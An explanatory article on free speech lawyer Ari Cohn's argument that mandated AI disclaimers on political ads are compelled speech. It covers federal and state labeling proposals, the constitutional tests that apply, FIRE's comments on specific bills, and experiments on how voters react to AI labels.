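# Ari Cohn on AI labels and disclosure mandates as compelled speech

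## Who is Ari Cohn, and what would AI disclosure laws require?

AI disclosure laws require someone to reveal that artificial intelligence made or altered content. In the United States, they are subject to the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak (compelled speech) as well as its power to silence them. Ari Cohn, an American free speech lawyer, argues that mandatory AI notices on political ads are compelled speech and that legislators have not offered a good enough reason for them.

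Cohn is based in Chicago. Early in his career he worked at the law firm Mayer Brown and in the US Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights, according to *Ari Cohn*, a biography from the Center for Assurance Research and Engineering. He then directed the program that defends students and professors at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a nonpartisan free speech group. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, hired him in 2021 as its first Free Speech Counsel. He held that post when he testified to the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration on September 27, 2023. His written testimony, *AI and the Future of our Elections* (2023), includes his argument about AI disclaimers. That November he also took part in one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reports that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer set up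 the forums because he thought committee hearings were not enough for the subject. By June 2025 Cohn had returned to FIRE as lead counsel for tech policy, the title given in *Ari Cohn*, a profile from Georgetown University's Berkley Center.

### Three kinds of mandate

The term "AI labeling" covers legal duties that have little in common. One is to include a visible or audible disclaimer in political ads that contain AI-made material. A broader law could require the same notice on AI content generally, including a satirist's video, a novelist's book cover and a furniture shop's catalog.

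A latent disclosure is a machine-readable mark or metadata that records a file's AI origin. The developer of an image or video generator builds the software to include one in every file it produces. Viewers do not see it, but a platform or detection tool can read it. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires large providers to include disclosures of this kind.

Cohn's testimony is about political ads, and his argument does not automatically apply to latent disclosures. A latent disclosure does not change how a campaign's message looks or sounds, and a software company, rather than the speaker, must include it.

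### Two federal proposals

Senator Amy Klobuchar, who chaired the committee that heard Cohn, introduced S. 1596 in May 2023 with two fellow Democrats. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (2023), would have required advertisers to include a clear and conspicuous disclosure in any covered ad containing an image or video footage "generated in whole or in part" with generative AI. To be sure of complying in a video ad with sound, the advertiser would have had to display the disclosure in writing for at least four seconds and have it spoken for at least three. The lettering would have had to be at least as large as most of the other text in the ad.

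Cohn described the bill as covering ads that someone pays to place or promote online, but it also covered other media. It applied to every communication covered by the existing federal disclaimer law, the source of the familiar "paid for by" lines, which already reached broadcasting, print and mail. The bill also widened part of that law to include paid ads on websites and apps with 50 million or more monthly US visitors. Its trigger was oddly narrow, though. Only images and footage required the notice, so a radio ad built entirely on a cloned voice would not have needed one.

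The trigger did not require that the image deceive anyone, though the bill left the exact wording, and the definition of AI-generated content, to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), with an instruction to consider uses that carry a high risk of spreading misinformation. A careful commission might have used that instruction to leave out trivial uses of AI, but the bill never became law. Madison Alder of FedScoop reported in 2024 that only Democrats had supported it. The Lobby's tracking page, *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (2023), lists only one action, the bill's referral to Klobuchar's committee on the day she introduced it. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

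The second proposal came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations. In July 2024 its members voted 3–2 along party lines to seek comment on a disclosure rule (MB Docket 24-211). The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) covered candidate ads and issue ads. The disclosure would read, "This message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence."

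The FCC's proposal would require the station, rather than the campaign, to make the disclosure. When selling airtime, the station would ask the buyer whether the ad contained AI-generated content, and it could generally rely on the answer. If the buyer said yes, the station would run the disclosure sentence immediately before or during the ad. A television station could read it aloud or show it for four seconds in letters at least four percent of the picture's height. The station would also put a notice in its online political file, the public record of who buys political airtime. Cable and satellite operators would have similar duties for programming they control, but the FCC could not regulate ads on social media.

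The definition of AI-generated content was broad, covering images, audio and video "generated using computational technology" or another machine-based system that portrayed a person's appearance, speech or conduct, or an event or situation. Most state laws at the time applied only to deceptive AI content. The law firm Pillsbury read the definition as covering even software that adjusts a video's contrast. That example may be a stretch, since adjusting footage is not obviously "generating" it, but the definition seems to clearly cover ordinary computer animation.

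Brendan Carr, one of the two Republicans who voted no, objected in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024) to "new controls on political speech" shortly before an election. The FEC's chairman claimed that his agency alone had authority over the matter, and FIRE filed a comment arguing that the FCC lacked the power to adopt the rule. Broadband Breakfast reported that Carr later told a webinar he saw no way for the rule to take effect before the 2024 vote. He became the FCC's chairman in January 2025. According to Broadcast Law Blog's *artificial intelligence in political ads*, efforts by the FCC, the FEC and Congress had produced no national rules by March 2026, while most states had adopted their own.

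In July 2026, a U.S. senator introduced the *AI Ads Act*, which takes a different approach. It would clarify that the existing ban on fraudulently posing as a campaign covers AI-made content.

### Why a required notice counts as a speech restriction

The FCC defended its proposal partly by saying that it "would not prevent anyone from speaking". That defense addresses censorship but not compelled speech, which American courts consider nearly as serious.

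The legal scholar Eugene Volokh explains why in *The Law of Compelled Speech*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*. Some compulsions also restrict speech. A duty that applies only to people who say a certain thing works like a tax on saying it. A duty to insert material into a newspaper, leaflet or fundraising pitch stops speakers from producing the version they wanted. And a duty to reveal something sensitive, such as the author's name, can frighten people out of speaking at all. Volokh notes that the Supreme Court has applied the point about inserted material to compelled facts as well as opinions, so the government can't justify a required notice just by saying it is true.

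An AI disclaimer fits the first two descriptions fairly well. Three seconds of required speech take up a tenth of a 30-second ad, time the campaign paid for and would otherwise have used for its own message. The notice also changes what viewers hear and may make them doubt the rest of the ad. The FCC version is a harder case because the station would speak alongside the ad, but the commission still thought it had to argue that the rule respected the sponsors' rights as well as the stations'.

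A required notice can still be constitutional. Volokh treats such compulsions as presumptively invalid, but the government can rebut the presumption. How hard that is depends on the test a court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) compares the strict, intermediate and *Zauderer* tests. Cohn applied a different test to S. 1596, the exacting test, which comes from election law.

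| Test | Where courts usually apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate the content of speech, political speech above all | A compelling interest; narrow tailoring, meaning the law burdens no more speech than its purpose needs; and no less restrictive means that would work |
| Exacting scrutiny | Election disclosure rules, such as naming who paid for an ad | A substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important interest |
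| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech, meaning speech that proposes a commercial transaction | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* test | Purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, and a duty that is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, but most disclosure laws reviewed under *Zauderer* are upheld. Exacting scrutiny falls somewhere between the two. It became stricter in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), a case about charities' donor lists, when the Supreme Court held that it requires a law to be narrowly tailored, as strict scrutiny does, though not to use the least restrictive means.

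### *Zauderer* and *NIFLA*

The lenient test takes its name from Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer who advertised for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. His ad promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees. It did not mention that they might still owe court costs, which many readers would not distinguish from fees. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure. The Court reasoned that an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding plain facts about the terms of his own service.

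In 2018 the Court limited that permission in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*), a case about a California law on crisis pregnancy centers, which counsel women against abortion. Licensed centers had to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Unlicensed centers had to say on site and in their advertising that they had no license and no licensed medical provider.

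The Court rejected both notices. It refused to apply *Zauderer* to the licensed centers' notice because the information was about the state's services, not the centers' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The notice then failed intermediate scrutiny. The Court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied to the unlicensed centers' notice, because that notice failed even that test. California had shown only a hypothetical harm, and the burden was heavy. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would also have had to carry a 29-word statement, in many languages in some counties.

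### One sentence under different tests

Suppose a law requires the words "This ad was made with AI."

If a court applies strict scrutiny to a law requiring AI disclosures on a campaign's online video, the government must identify an actual problem and show a direct causal link between the harm and the law. A general worry about deepfakes is not enough. The breadth of the requirement is probably the hardest part to defend, because the government must also explain why an ad with a computer-drawn skyline needs the same notice as one with a forged speech by the opponent, and why labeling only forgeries, or leaving the candidate to rebut them publicly, would be inadequate.

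If the court instead treats the sentence as an election disclosure, the question becomes whether voters have an important use for the information. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that certain political ads identify who paid for them. The government would argue that "made with AI" similarly helps voters judge an ad. Cohn disagrees because he thinks the notice reveals only how the ad was made.

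In a clothing shop's ad where an AI-generated model wears the coat, the same sentence would be commercial speech and a factual statement about the shop's own ad. Under *Zauderer*, the government would need to show that the requirement is reasonably connected to a goal such as preventing shoppers from being misled about how the coat looks on a person, and provide evidence that the problem is real. Six words are also much easier to justify than California's 29. But Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that judges disagree about whether this lenient test extends beyond correcting misleading advertising. A judge who thinks it does not could apply intermediate scrutiny and ask whether the state needed a notice on every AI-assisted ad.

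Broadcasters have traditionally had weaker First Amendment protection than newspapers or websites, and the FCC argued that even a content-based rule for them would face only intermediate scrutiny. On that view, if a campaign ran the same video with the same six-word disclosure on television and online, the government would have less to prove in defending the requirement for the television version.

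## Why does Cohn say disclaimers on political ads are unconstitutional?

Cohn's argument about disclaimers takes up about a page at the end of his 2023 testimony. He spends most of the testimony criticizing a different bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 2770), which would have banned deceptive AI media about federal candidates. At the hearing where Cohn testified, Klobuchar said the ban and the disclaimer bill would work together. The ban would deal with the worst deepfakes, and disclaimers would cover "other types of ads", so that voters would at least know a campaign was using AI. Supporters of the disclaimer bill therefore had to explain why voters would still need a notice on other ads if a ban removed the forgeries.

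### From *Citizens United* to *McIntyre*

Cohn first concedes that a required disclosure may do less First Amendment harm than a ban, because the speaker can still run the ad. He therefore applies exacting scrutiny, the test from *Citizens United*, to the disclosure requirement and strict scrutiny to the ban.

The government's obvious defense is its interest in informing voters, which the Court accepted in *Citizens United*. Cohn argues that this interest covers disclosing only who gives money to campaigns, which helps prevent corruption, and who is behind a paid ad, which helps voters judge whether to believe it. An AI notice discloses only how an ad was made, which Cohn considers no more relevant than the brand of camera used.

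Cohn cites *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) to argue that a disclaimer's usefulness to voters is not enough to justify requiring it. Margaret McIntyre had handed out unsigned leaflets against a proposed school tax, and Ohio fined her under a law that required campaign literature to name the person responsible. The Supreme Court sided with McIntyre, holding that a "simple interest in providing voters with additional relevant information" does not justify making a writer include something she would otherwise leave out. By the same reasoning, Congress presumably cannot make a campaign reveal its editing tools just because voters would like to know.

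This reading of the cases is reasonable, but it isn't the only one. McIntyre was one person handing out leaflets. Fifteen years later, in *Citizens United*, the Court upheld sponsor disclaimers on television ads based on the informational interest alone. That interest therefore carries more weight against an organization buying airtime than the *McIntyre* sentence suggests. The Court also had no reason to decide whether the interest extends beyond money and sponsors, because nobody had asked it about other disclosures. The consumer group Public Citizen supported the FCC's proposal. Its comment, *FCC Proposal on AI-Generated Content in Political Advertisements*, draws from *Citizens United* the broader principle that the government may require disclosures that keep the public from being misled.

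Cohn's distinction between an ad's source and how it was made is also hard to maintain when the ad uses a cloned voice. If a radio ad plays what sounds like a senator admitting to a bribe, listeners who hear the notice "AI made this voice" learn that the senator isn't speaking, which is very close to learning the source. The camera comparison does seem right for a computer-drawn skyline. Cohn's argument about the government's interest is therefore strong against requiring a notice on every AI-assisted ad, but much weaker against requiring one on forgeries.

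Cohn cites neither *Zauderer* nor *NIFLA* in his testimony, and neither case appears in the reply comment that he and three colleagues signed and TechFreedom (2024) filed with the FCC. Leaving out *Zauderer* makes sense, since its lenient test applies to commercial speech and Cohn argues elsewhere in the testimony that the government cannot carry assumptions from consumer protection law over to political speech. *NIFLA* might have helped him, because the Court rejected a notice in that case partly because no harm had been proven. It is odder that he omits *Bonta*, which added narrow tailoring to exacting scrutiny, because his next objection is about tailoring.

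### The same label on very different ads

Suppose a law requires any campaign ad produced with AI to carry the label "This ad was made with AI." A candidate for Congress films an ad in her kitchen, and her editor uses an AI tool to remove the refrigerator's hum. Every word and image is real. Her opponent then runs an ad with a fabricated video in which she promises to close the local hospital. Both ads carry the same label, so voters cannot tell from it which ad contains the lie.

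If the opponent instead uses ordinary software to splice real footage so that she seems to make the same promise, the ad is as misleading as the fabricated one but carries no label. Campaigns have long been accused of this kind of editing. Cohn's examples include a 2020 Biden ad that critics said cut more than a dozen sentences from a Trump rally speech, making Trump appear to call COVID-19 a hoax.

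Cohn argues that the requirement is so broad that its labels would give voters no information. AI tools already correct color, reduce noise, remove background objects and write captions, so nearly every ad would need a label, and "if everything has a disclosure, nothing has a disclosure". He also argues that labeling so many ads would help bad actors hide, because a forger's notice would look like everyone else's. Campaigns might label even more ads out of caution. FCC Commissioner Nathan Simington, quoted in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, asked why advertisers would not label most or all of their ads.

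Cohn's list of routine tools overstates what S. 1596 covered. The bill would not have required a disclaimer for removing a hum from the soundtrack, and probably not for correcting color either. His objection applies better to the FCC's proposal, which was worded much more broadly.

Several groups that disagreed with Cohn about disclosure agreed with him about that wording. Public Citizen warned that an overbroad requirement would lose its benefits and asked the FCC to cover only content that AI had "completely or primarily generated or significantly edited". The American Civil Liberties Union, which TechFreedom quotes in its reply, said the definition covered much content that was not deceptive. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) wanted more disclosure, but it also pointed out that an AI jingle is very different from a deepfake of an opponent, and argued that voters need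 to know how a campaign used AI. Among the rule's opponents, the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), which TechFreedom also quotes, warned that virtually all political ads could need the notice, leaving voters unable to tell a deceptive AI ad from one that used an AI tool to change a candidate's hair color.

A 2025 attack ad shows why EPIC's point matters. During that year's government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an AI-made video of Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. The committee defended it by saying the words were Schumer's own, Newsday reported, but the footage of him saying them was fabricated. The ad had an AI disclaimer, but a viewer who knows only that AI was involved has to guess whether the campaign invented the pictures, the words or both.

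Cohn is mostly objecting here to how legislators draft disclosure rules, and better drafting could address much of his objection. A rule limited to realistic fabrications of real people would not cover the kitchen ad. Cohn allows for such a rule, saying that if the government has a sufficient interest, it must write the requirement with "the utmost care and precision".

A narrower rule has its own problem. At the Senate's AI Insight Forum in November 2023, Cohn warned that voters may trust fakes that carry no label. In his September testimony, he made a similar point about the proposed ban, saying that voters who think the law has removed deepfakes may be less wary of foreign ones. His warning about unlabeled fakes is in tension with his claim that people will tune labels out, since a missing label can only reassure someone who still pays attention to labels. Both could be true under different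 laws, because voters may ignore a label that appears on everything but take a missing label as a sign of authenticity if only forgeries have to carry one.

### What Cohn would do instead

Cohn would leave most false campaign speech to counterspeech, in which the candidate and her supporters answer it publicly. He cites courts that consider political campaigns the setting where this works best. He accepts that a fake released just before an election may leave too little time for a reply, but thinks the time needed is shrinking because a rebuttal can go viral too.

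He would rely on existing law to deal with lies about how, when and where to vote, since it applies whatever tool the liar uses. One of his examples is a civil suit over robocalls that falsely told Black voters that police and debt collectors would use personal information from people who voted by mail. Existing law also covers defamation and fraud, such as a fake video of a candidate asking for donations.

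Public Citizen thinks counterspeech fails against deepfakes in particular. A candidate can dispute a false claim about her, but if an ad shows her saying something she never said, she has to persuade people not to believe their own eyes and ears. Public Citizen compares this to the difference between hearsay and direct evidence. It also argues that disclosure is the less restrictive alternative, since the other option is a ban.

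The point about evidence is good, and Cohn does not really answer it in his testimony. He saw no obvious reason why true speech could not counter AI fakes as it counters manually edited ones. But a mandatory label is a doubtful remedy for the worst cases, because it relies on someone who would fake a rival's confession to label it as fake. Foreign operators are largely beyond the reach of American law, and Cohn wrote in 2023 that no reliable technology could detect whether AI had produced a piece of media. Campaigns with lawyers and a reputation to protect are the most likely to comply.

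### The dispute over content neutrality

By September 2024 Cohn was arguing for a tougher test. In a statement that TechFreedom released with its opening comments to the FCC, he said that the proposed rule "singles out political speech" and would face strict scrutiny, or at least exacting scrutiny. He added that the rule would cover more speech as AI became more common.

Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, argued the opposite: that the rule was content-neutral because it regulated how an ad communicates and not its message. Courts usually apply at most intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral rules, so the government would have less to prove.

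TechFreedom replied that Public Knowledge had skipped the question a court asks before whether a rule changes what an ad says, which is whether the rule treats one kind of speech differently from others. The FCC's rule would let a car dealer use an AI voice on television without any notice but require one from a candidate using the same voice. TechFreedom cited cases in which courts applied strict scrutiny to local ordinances that restricted political signs but not other signs. It also pointed out that Public Knowledge wanted the FCC to narrow the rule to "potentially deceptive" AI content, and nobody can decide whether an ad is potentially deceptive without looking at its content.

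TechFreedom seems right about neutrality. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic, even if it favors no side. But a content-based law does not automatically get strict scrutiny. The Court applied the exacting test to the "paid for by" requirement, which also covers only political ads. The sign cases involved limits on putting up signs, which burden speech more than a required notice does.

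TechFreedom listed Public Citizen alongside Public Knowledge, which is only partly accurate. Public Citizen used the term "content-neutral" mainly to argue that the notices would not violate a federal law that bars stations from censoring candidates' ads. On the First Amendment, it argued that the rule would survive even exacting scrutiny.

TechFreedom's objections are hard to satisfy together, because a rule covering all AI content is too broad, and narrowing it to deceptive content makes it more obviously content-based. This is a serious problem for legislators if a court applies strict scrutiny. It is a much smaller problem under exacting scrutiny, where a disclosure rule can depend on content and still pass if it is narrow enough.

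### What happens when voters see a label

TechFreedom also predicted that a required disclosure would change candidates' behavior, asking in its opening comments how many would give up their most effective way of presenting a position for fear that the disclosure would weaken the ad. When it filed its reply, it could cite *In Disclaimers We Trust*, an experiment that Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy released in October 2024.

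More than 1,000 people took part in the study, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. Brennen described the design in an interview with Marketplace, *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Each participant watched two ads for invented candidates in county commission races. Each ad carried Michigan's required label, Florida's, or none, and the candidate appeared to be a Republican, a Democrat or neither. Michigan's label says that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows speech or conduct that did not occur. Florida's says that someone created the video wholly or partly with generative AI. Participants then rated the candidates' appeal and trustworthiness and the ad's accuracy, and said whether they would like, share or flag it on social media.

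When an ad carried an AI label, participants generally found the candidate who ran it less trustworthy and less appealing, thought the ad less accurate, and were more likely to flag it. Brennen called the effects "honestly pretty small", partly because many viewers never noticed the label. People gave lower ratings to candidates from their own party and nonpartisan candidates, but not necessarily to those from the other party, whom they already rated poorly. In attack ads, the label lowered ratings of the attacker but didn't help the candidate under attack.

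TechFreedom quoted the researchers' tentative view, based on initial results, that "the costs of requiring disclaimers may outweigh the benefits". TechFreedom went further and predicted ads full of "pops, buzzes, and hisses", because campaigns would stop using audio software. That is unlikely, because the labels have small effects and many viewers miss them. TechFreedom's prediction is also hard to reconcile with Cohn's claim that labels will end up on every ad, since campaigns that avoid AI would not need the label.

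*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no penalty for AI labels. Researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect persuasion, judgments of accuracy or willingness to share. The messages didn't come from a candidate, so perhaps the results differ because viewers hold AI use against a politician without discounting the argument, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

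*AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, in Campaigns & Elections, describes a third experiment, sponsored by the consultants' trade group. The AAPC Foundation made two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate, one with no AI content and one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions for the candidate. Different viewers saw each version with or without the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment. Approval fell sharply when the disclaimer appeared, even on the ad with no AI content. Large type reduced trust, while many viewers missed the small type. Viewers who knew more about technology were less likely to report a loss of trust. The AAPC has an interest in the result, since it had opposed the FCC rule and its members make these ads, but the effect is in the same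 direction as the NYU finding.

The two ad experiments support TechFreedom's prediction that a label hurts a candidate. They also lend some support to Cohn's claim that a generic label does not help voters sort ads, since the NYU team found the same pattern for deceptive and more harmless uses of AI. They do not support his claim that labels would give cover to bad actors. For now, a label on an attack ad hurts the attacker, though that might change if every ad had one. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, studied US candidates from 2023 to 2025 and found growing use of AI, some of it undisclosed. They note that state laws mainly target "materially deceptive" content, which helps explain why Cohn's flood of labels has not arrived. It also means that voters see a good deal of AI content without a label, the situation he warned about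 in November 2023.

Damage to a candidate's image does not by itself show that a label misled people. A notice that the sponsor had a fraud conviction would also lower ratings, but it would leave voters better informed. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* called the NYU result a fair response to politicians who use AI to mislead. But participants also marked down candidates whose use of AI was harmless. Some of them may dislike AI in politics, so the label told them something true that they cared about, while others may have been misled into thinking the ad was fake. The ratings don't distinguish between these reactions. The AAPC Foundation's result for the AI-free ad doesn't either, because the label on that ad was false.

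There is some direct evidence that labels inform viewers. Brennen told Marketplace that people who saw Michigan's label, or no label, tended to attribute the ad to ordinary video editing, and did not assume AI was involved unless they saw a label that mentioned AI. But viewers can know that AI was involved without knowing what is real. Public Citizen had predicted that robust disclosures could "largely cure" the harm of deepfakes. The attack-ad result counts against that prediction, since the label did not improve the target's ratings.

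A better test would be to ask viewers whether the events in the ad happened. A useful label would make them less likely to believe the fabricated hospital promise was real, without making them doubt the candidate in her kitchen. A state with evidence of both would have a good answer to Cohn's tailoring objection.

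## How did the argument figure in FIRE's comments on specific bills?

FIRE has made much the same case as Cohn against AI disclosure laws, but other people wrote most of it. On September 19, 2024, while Cohn was still at TechFreedom, FIRE filed its comment on the FCC's proposal, signed by Robert Corn-Revere, Ronnie London, Aaron Terr and John Coleman. Coleman, FIRE's legislative counsel, has since testified about AI legislation in Washington State and Kentucky.

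Cohn does not seem to have published anything about AI labels since he returned to FIRE. He discussed AI regulation at length on the group's podcast in July 2025, but the *So to Speak podcast transcript* contains nothing from him on labels or watermarks.

### The comment to the FCC

FIRE argued that the FCC's rule should face strict scrutiny because it compelled speech and singled out political ads. Cohn had applied exacting scrutiny, a less demanding test, to S. 1596. FIRE also cited *NIFLA* in a footnote to argue that the lenient *Zauderer* test does not apply to political speech. Cohn had mentioned neither case in his testimony.

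Much of FIRE's constitutional argument, though, is that the rule would fail even intermediate scrutiny. The FCC had treated the rule as content-neutral and suggested a more lenient "heightened rational basis" test, while claiming that the rule would also pass intermediate scrutiny. FIRE replied that intermediate scrutiny requires evidence of a real harm, and that the FCC had devoted only two paragraphs to AI in political ads and had shown only that AI might deceive voters. FIRE also argued that the rule would do little about any such harm because it would not cover social media. It compared the rule to a Maryland law on online political ads that a federal appeals court rejected in *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), partly because the law covered paid ads while Russian operatives had mostly used unpaid posts. The court also objected that Maryland had put the burden on the websites carrying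 the ads rather than on the people buying them, and FIRE objected that the FCC's rule did the same to stations.

The complaints about social media and stations are good, but they apply more to the FCC than to disclaimers in general. S. 1596 covered online ads and made the advertiser responsible for the disclaimer. FIRE even wrote that, if the Constitution allows any AI disclosures in political ads, requiring the speakers to make them would be less restrictive and more effective.

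Cohn expected viewers to tune the notices out, but FIRE expected them to treat a notice as "an admission that the political ad is likely to be false or misleading". It concluded that the notices themselves would be deceptive, since honest uses of AI are likely to far outnumber dishonest ones. One of its examples was Representative Jennifer Wexton, who addressed the House in July 2024 in an AI-generated version of her own voice because a progressive disease had weakened her speech. If she had used that voice in a television ad, the station would have had to run the same notice as it would for a forged recording of her opponent.

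FIRE cited as evidence a poll showing that Americans worry about deepfakes, but the poll doesn't establish how they would interpret a label. The later experiments on campaign ads give each prediction some support, because labels hurt the candidates who ran the ads but many viewers didn't notice the labels.

### Washington's law on hidden marks

As introduced, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1170* (2025) would have regulated AI companies with more than a million monthly users, rather than campaign ads. If someone used a company's image generator to make a picture of a flooded street, the software would have had to embed a latent disclosure in the file with the names of the company and the system, the version number, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The company would also have had to offer a free tool that let anyone upload the picture or paste in a link to check whether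 that company's system had made or altered it. The company would have had to offer users a visible label as well, but they could decline it.

The tool had to detect only the company's own output. It could return nothing for a picture from a rival's generator, or for one whose mark someone had removed, so a blank result would not show that a picture was real.

Kemp, in *State of Washington Looks to Make AI More Transparent*, describes Washington's HB 1170 as modeled on California's AI Transparency Act, which Kemp helped draft. FIRE opposed the bill in its 2025 article *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, complaining that HB 1170 and similar bills in Massachusetts, New York and Texas "are not aimed at any specific problem at all". FIRE argued that a law compelling speech has to be tailored to some interest, and that these bills required a mark on nearly all AI-generated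 media, whatever it showed.

This was a fair criticism of the text, which did not state a purpose. A rewritten version, the Washington State Legislature's *An Act Relating to informing users when content is developed or modified*, added one, saying that the public was finding it hard to trust the "accuracy, authenticity, or origin" of information online. Legislators removed that statement before the bill passed. The omission probably wouldn't invalidate the law, because the state could still explain its purpose to a court. Consumer Reports' *CR submits testimony on Washington's AI content identification bill, HB 1170* cites fraud and misinformation, and Nickelsburg (2026), in *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors*, reports that Governor Bob Ferguson had asked for the bill to fight misinformation. It would be harder for the state to find evidence that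 hidden marks reduce fraud or misinformation.

FIRE also argued that the bill could make deception worse. It said the marks would make honest users look deceptive, which seems unlikely because viewers don't see the marks. Its stronger argument was that forgers could use tools from other states or countries, and people would take their unmarked fakes for real. Cohn had given a similar warning about unlabeled fakes in November 2023. A public detection tool might add to the problem, since people could take a blank result as a sign that the content is real. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026), opponents at the committee stage, including Coleman and two business groups, warned that removable watermarks would give users "a false sense of security".

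The bill passed anyway, by 46–3 in the Senate and 55–38 in the House, and Ferguson signed it on March 24, 2026. It takes effect on February 1, 2027. The final law, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), is much shorter than the original because legislators dropped both the detection tool and the optional visible label. It still requires a company to include data about a file's origin, "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable", in images, audio and video that its system creates or materially alters. The data must let a user assess whether the system was involved. Changing the color, cropping a picture and removing background noise are not material alterations, so the candidate who had a refrigerator's hum removed from her kitchen ad would not need a mark. That answers part of FIRE's complaint about breadth, though the law still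 covers harmless pictures made entirely with AI.

Consumer Reports (2026) told legislators that the bill would create no new obligations for companies operating nationally, because California already had a similar law. On the podcast, Cohn cited the same pattern as a reason to worry about state AI laws, since companies may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, leaving California or New York to set policy for the whole country. If both are right, Washington's law adds little burden of its own, so striking it down would do little to relieve companies.

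### Texas and Kentucky

The Texas bill, HB 366, was much closer to the laws Cohn had criticized. It would have required anyone who spent at least $100 on political advertising to put a disclaimer on political ads containing "altered media", and would have made violations a crime. FIRE attacked the bill shortly after the Texas House passed it, in *Don't let Texas criminalize free political speech* (2025), an essay for the Austin American-Statesman. The bill did not become law.

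FIRE's objection to this bill is hard to answer. The bill had no exception for satire, so a photo edited to give a politician a giant cartoon head would have needed a warning, even though nobody would think it was real. The $100 threshold also makes *McIntyre* a much better precedent against this bill than against S. 1596, because someone who spends $100 printing flyers or promoting a meme has more in common with Margaret McIntyre than with an organization buying airtime.

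Another Texas bill, SB 893, was narrower. It criminalized creating and sharing AI-generated media with intent to "deceive" and influence an election, unless the media carried a warning label. FIRE objected that the bill never defined "deceptive", which left prosecutors to decide what counted. FIRE had a point, and legislators could have written a definition, though they might reasonably complain that FIRE attacked the other bill for covering harmless content and this one for trying to exclude it.

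In January 2026 Coleman took the argument to a committee of the Kentucky legislature. Coleman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, said that mandatory labels and watermarks, like identity checks and limits on chatbots, face "substantial constitutional risk". He also asked legislators to revise parts of SB 4, a 2025 Kentucky law, because its disclosure and assessment requirements risked compelling speech.

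The written testimony does not treat watermarks separately from visible labels. Coleman's (2026) slides for the committee link watermarks and labels to the right to speak anonymously as well as to compelled speech. The anonymity objection would be strong against a watermark that named the user, but it is weak against Washington's law, which does not require any information about an identifiable person. The 2025 version was more open to this objection because a company might have been able to trace that version's unique identifier back to an account.

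### The federal labeling bills of 2026

Congress has considered broader mandates. A House bill from April 2026, the *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (Congress Docket, 2026), would require a disclosure on audio and visual content that generative AI created or substantially modified. The *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is more detailed. Senators Schatz, Curtis and Warner introduced it as S. 4915 on June 24, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee.

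The Senate bill would require AI companies to put both a visible or audible label and a machine-readable mark in the images, video and audio it covers. They would also have to make sure users and large platforms could detect the content. A platform that found a mark would have to tell its users that the content was AI-generated.

Schatz described the bill in a release from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) by saying that "if any digital content is made by AI, it should be labeled". The bill's text is much narrower. It covers content only if AI materially changed its meaning and a reasonable person would believe that AI had not generated it. The fabricated video of a candidate promising to close a hospital would need a label, but the kitchen ad would not, and the cartoon head probably wouldn't either. SB 893 lacked this kind of definition, which addresses much of Cohn's worry about labels on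 everything.

It would not satisfy FIRE. Content that looks real would need a label whether or not it harms anyone, so a satirist would have to label a convincing video unless the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would enforce the law, made an exception. The software would also add the label, so a campaign that used a commercial generator to make a realistic street scene would get footage with the disclaimer already embedded.

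### Can anyone reliably detect AI content?

Cohn's influence is easiest to see in what FIRE wrote about detection. He argued in 2023 that no reliable technology could determine whether AI had produced a piece of media. He said candidates could therefore use the proposed ban on deceptive AI content to challenge any media they disliked, and the cost of fighting their lawsuits would silence people. FIRE's 2025 article closely follows his wording but applies it to state laws on election deepfakes. The article also displays the sentence about detection beside its discussion of HB 1170, where that sentence fits badly.

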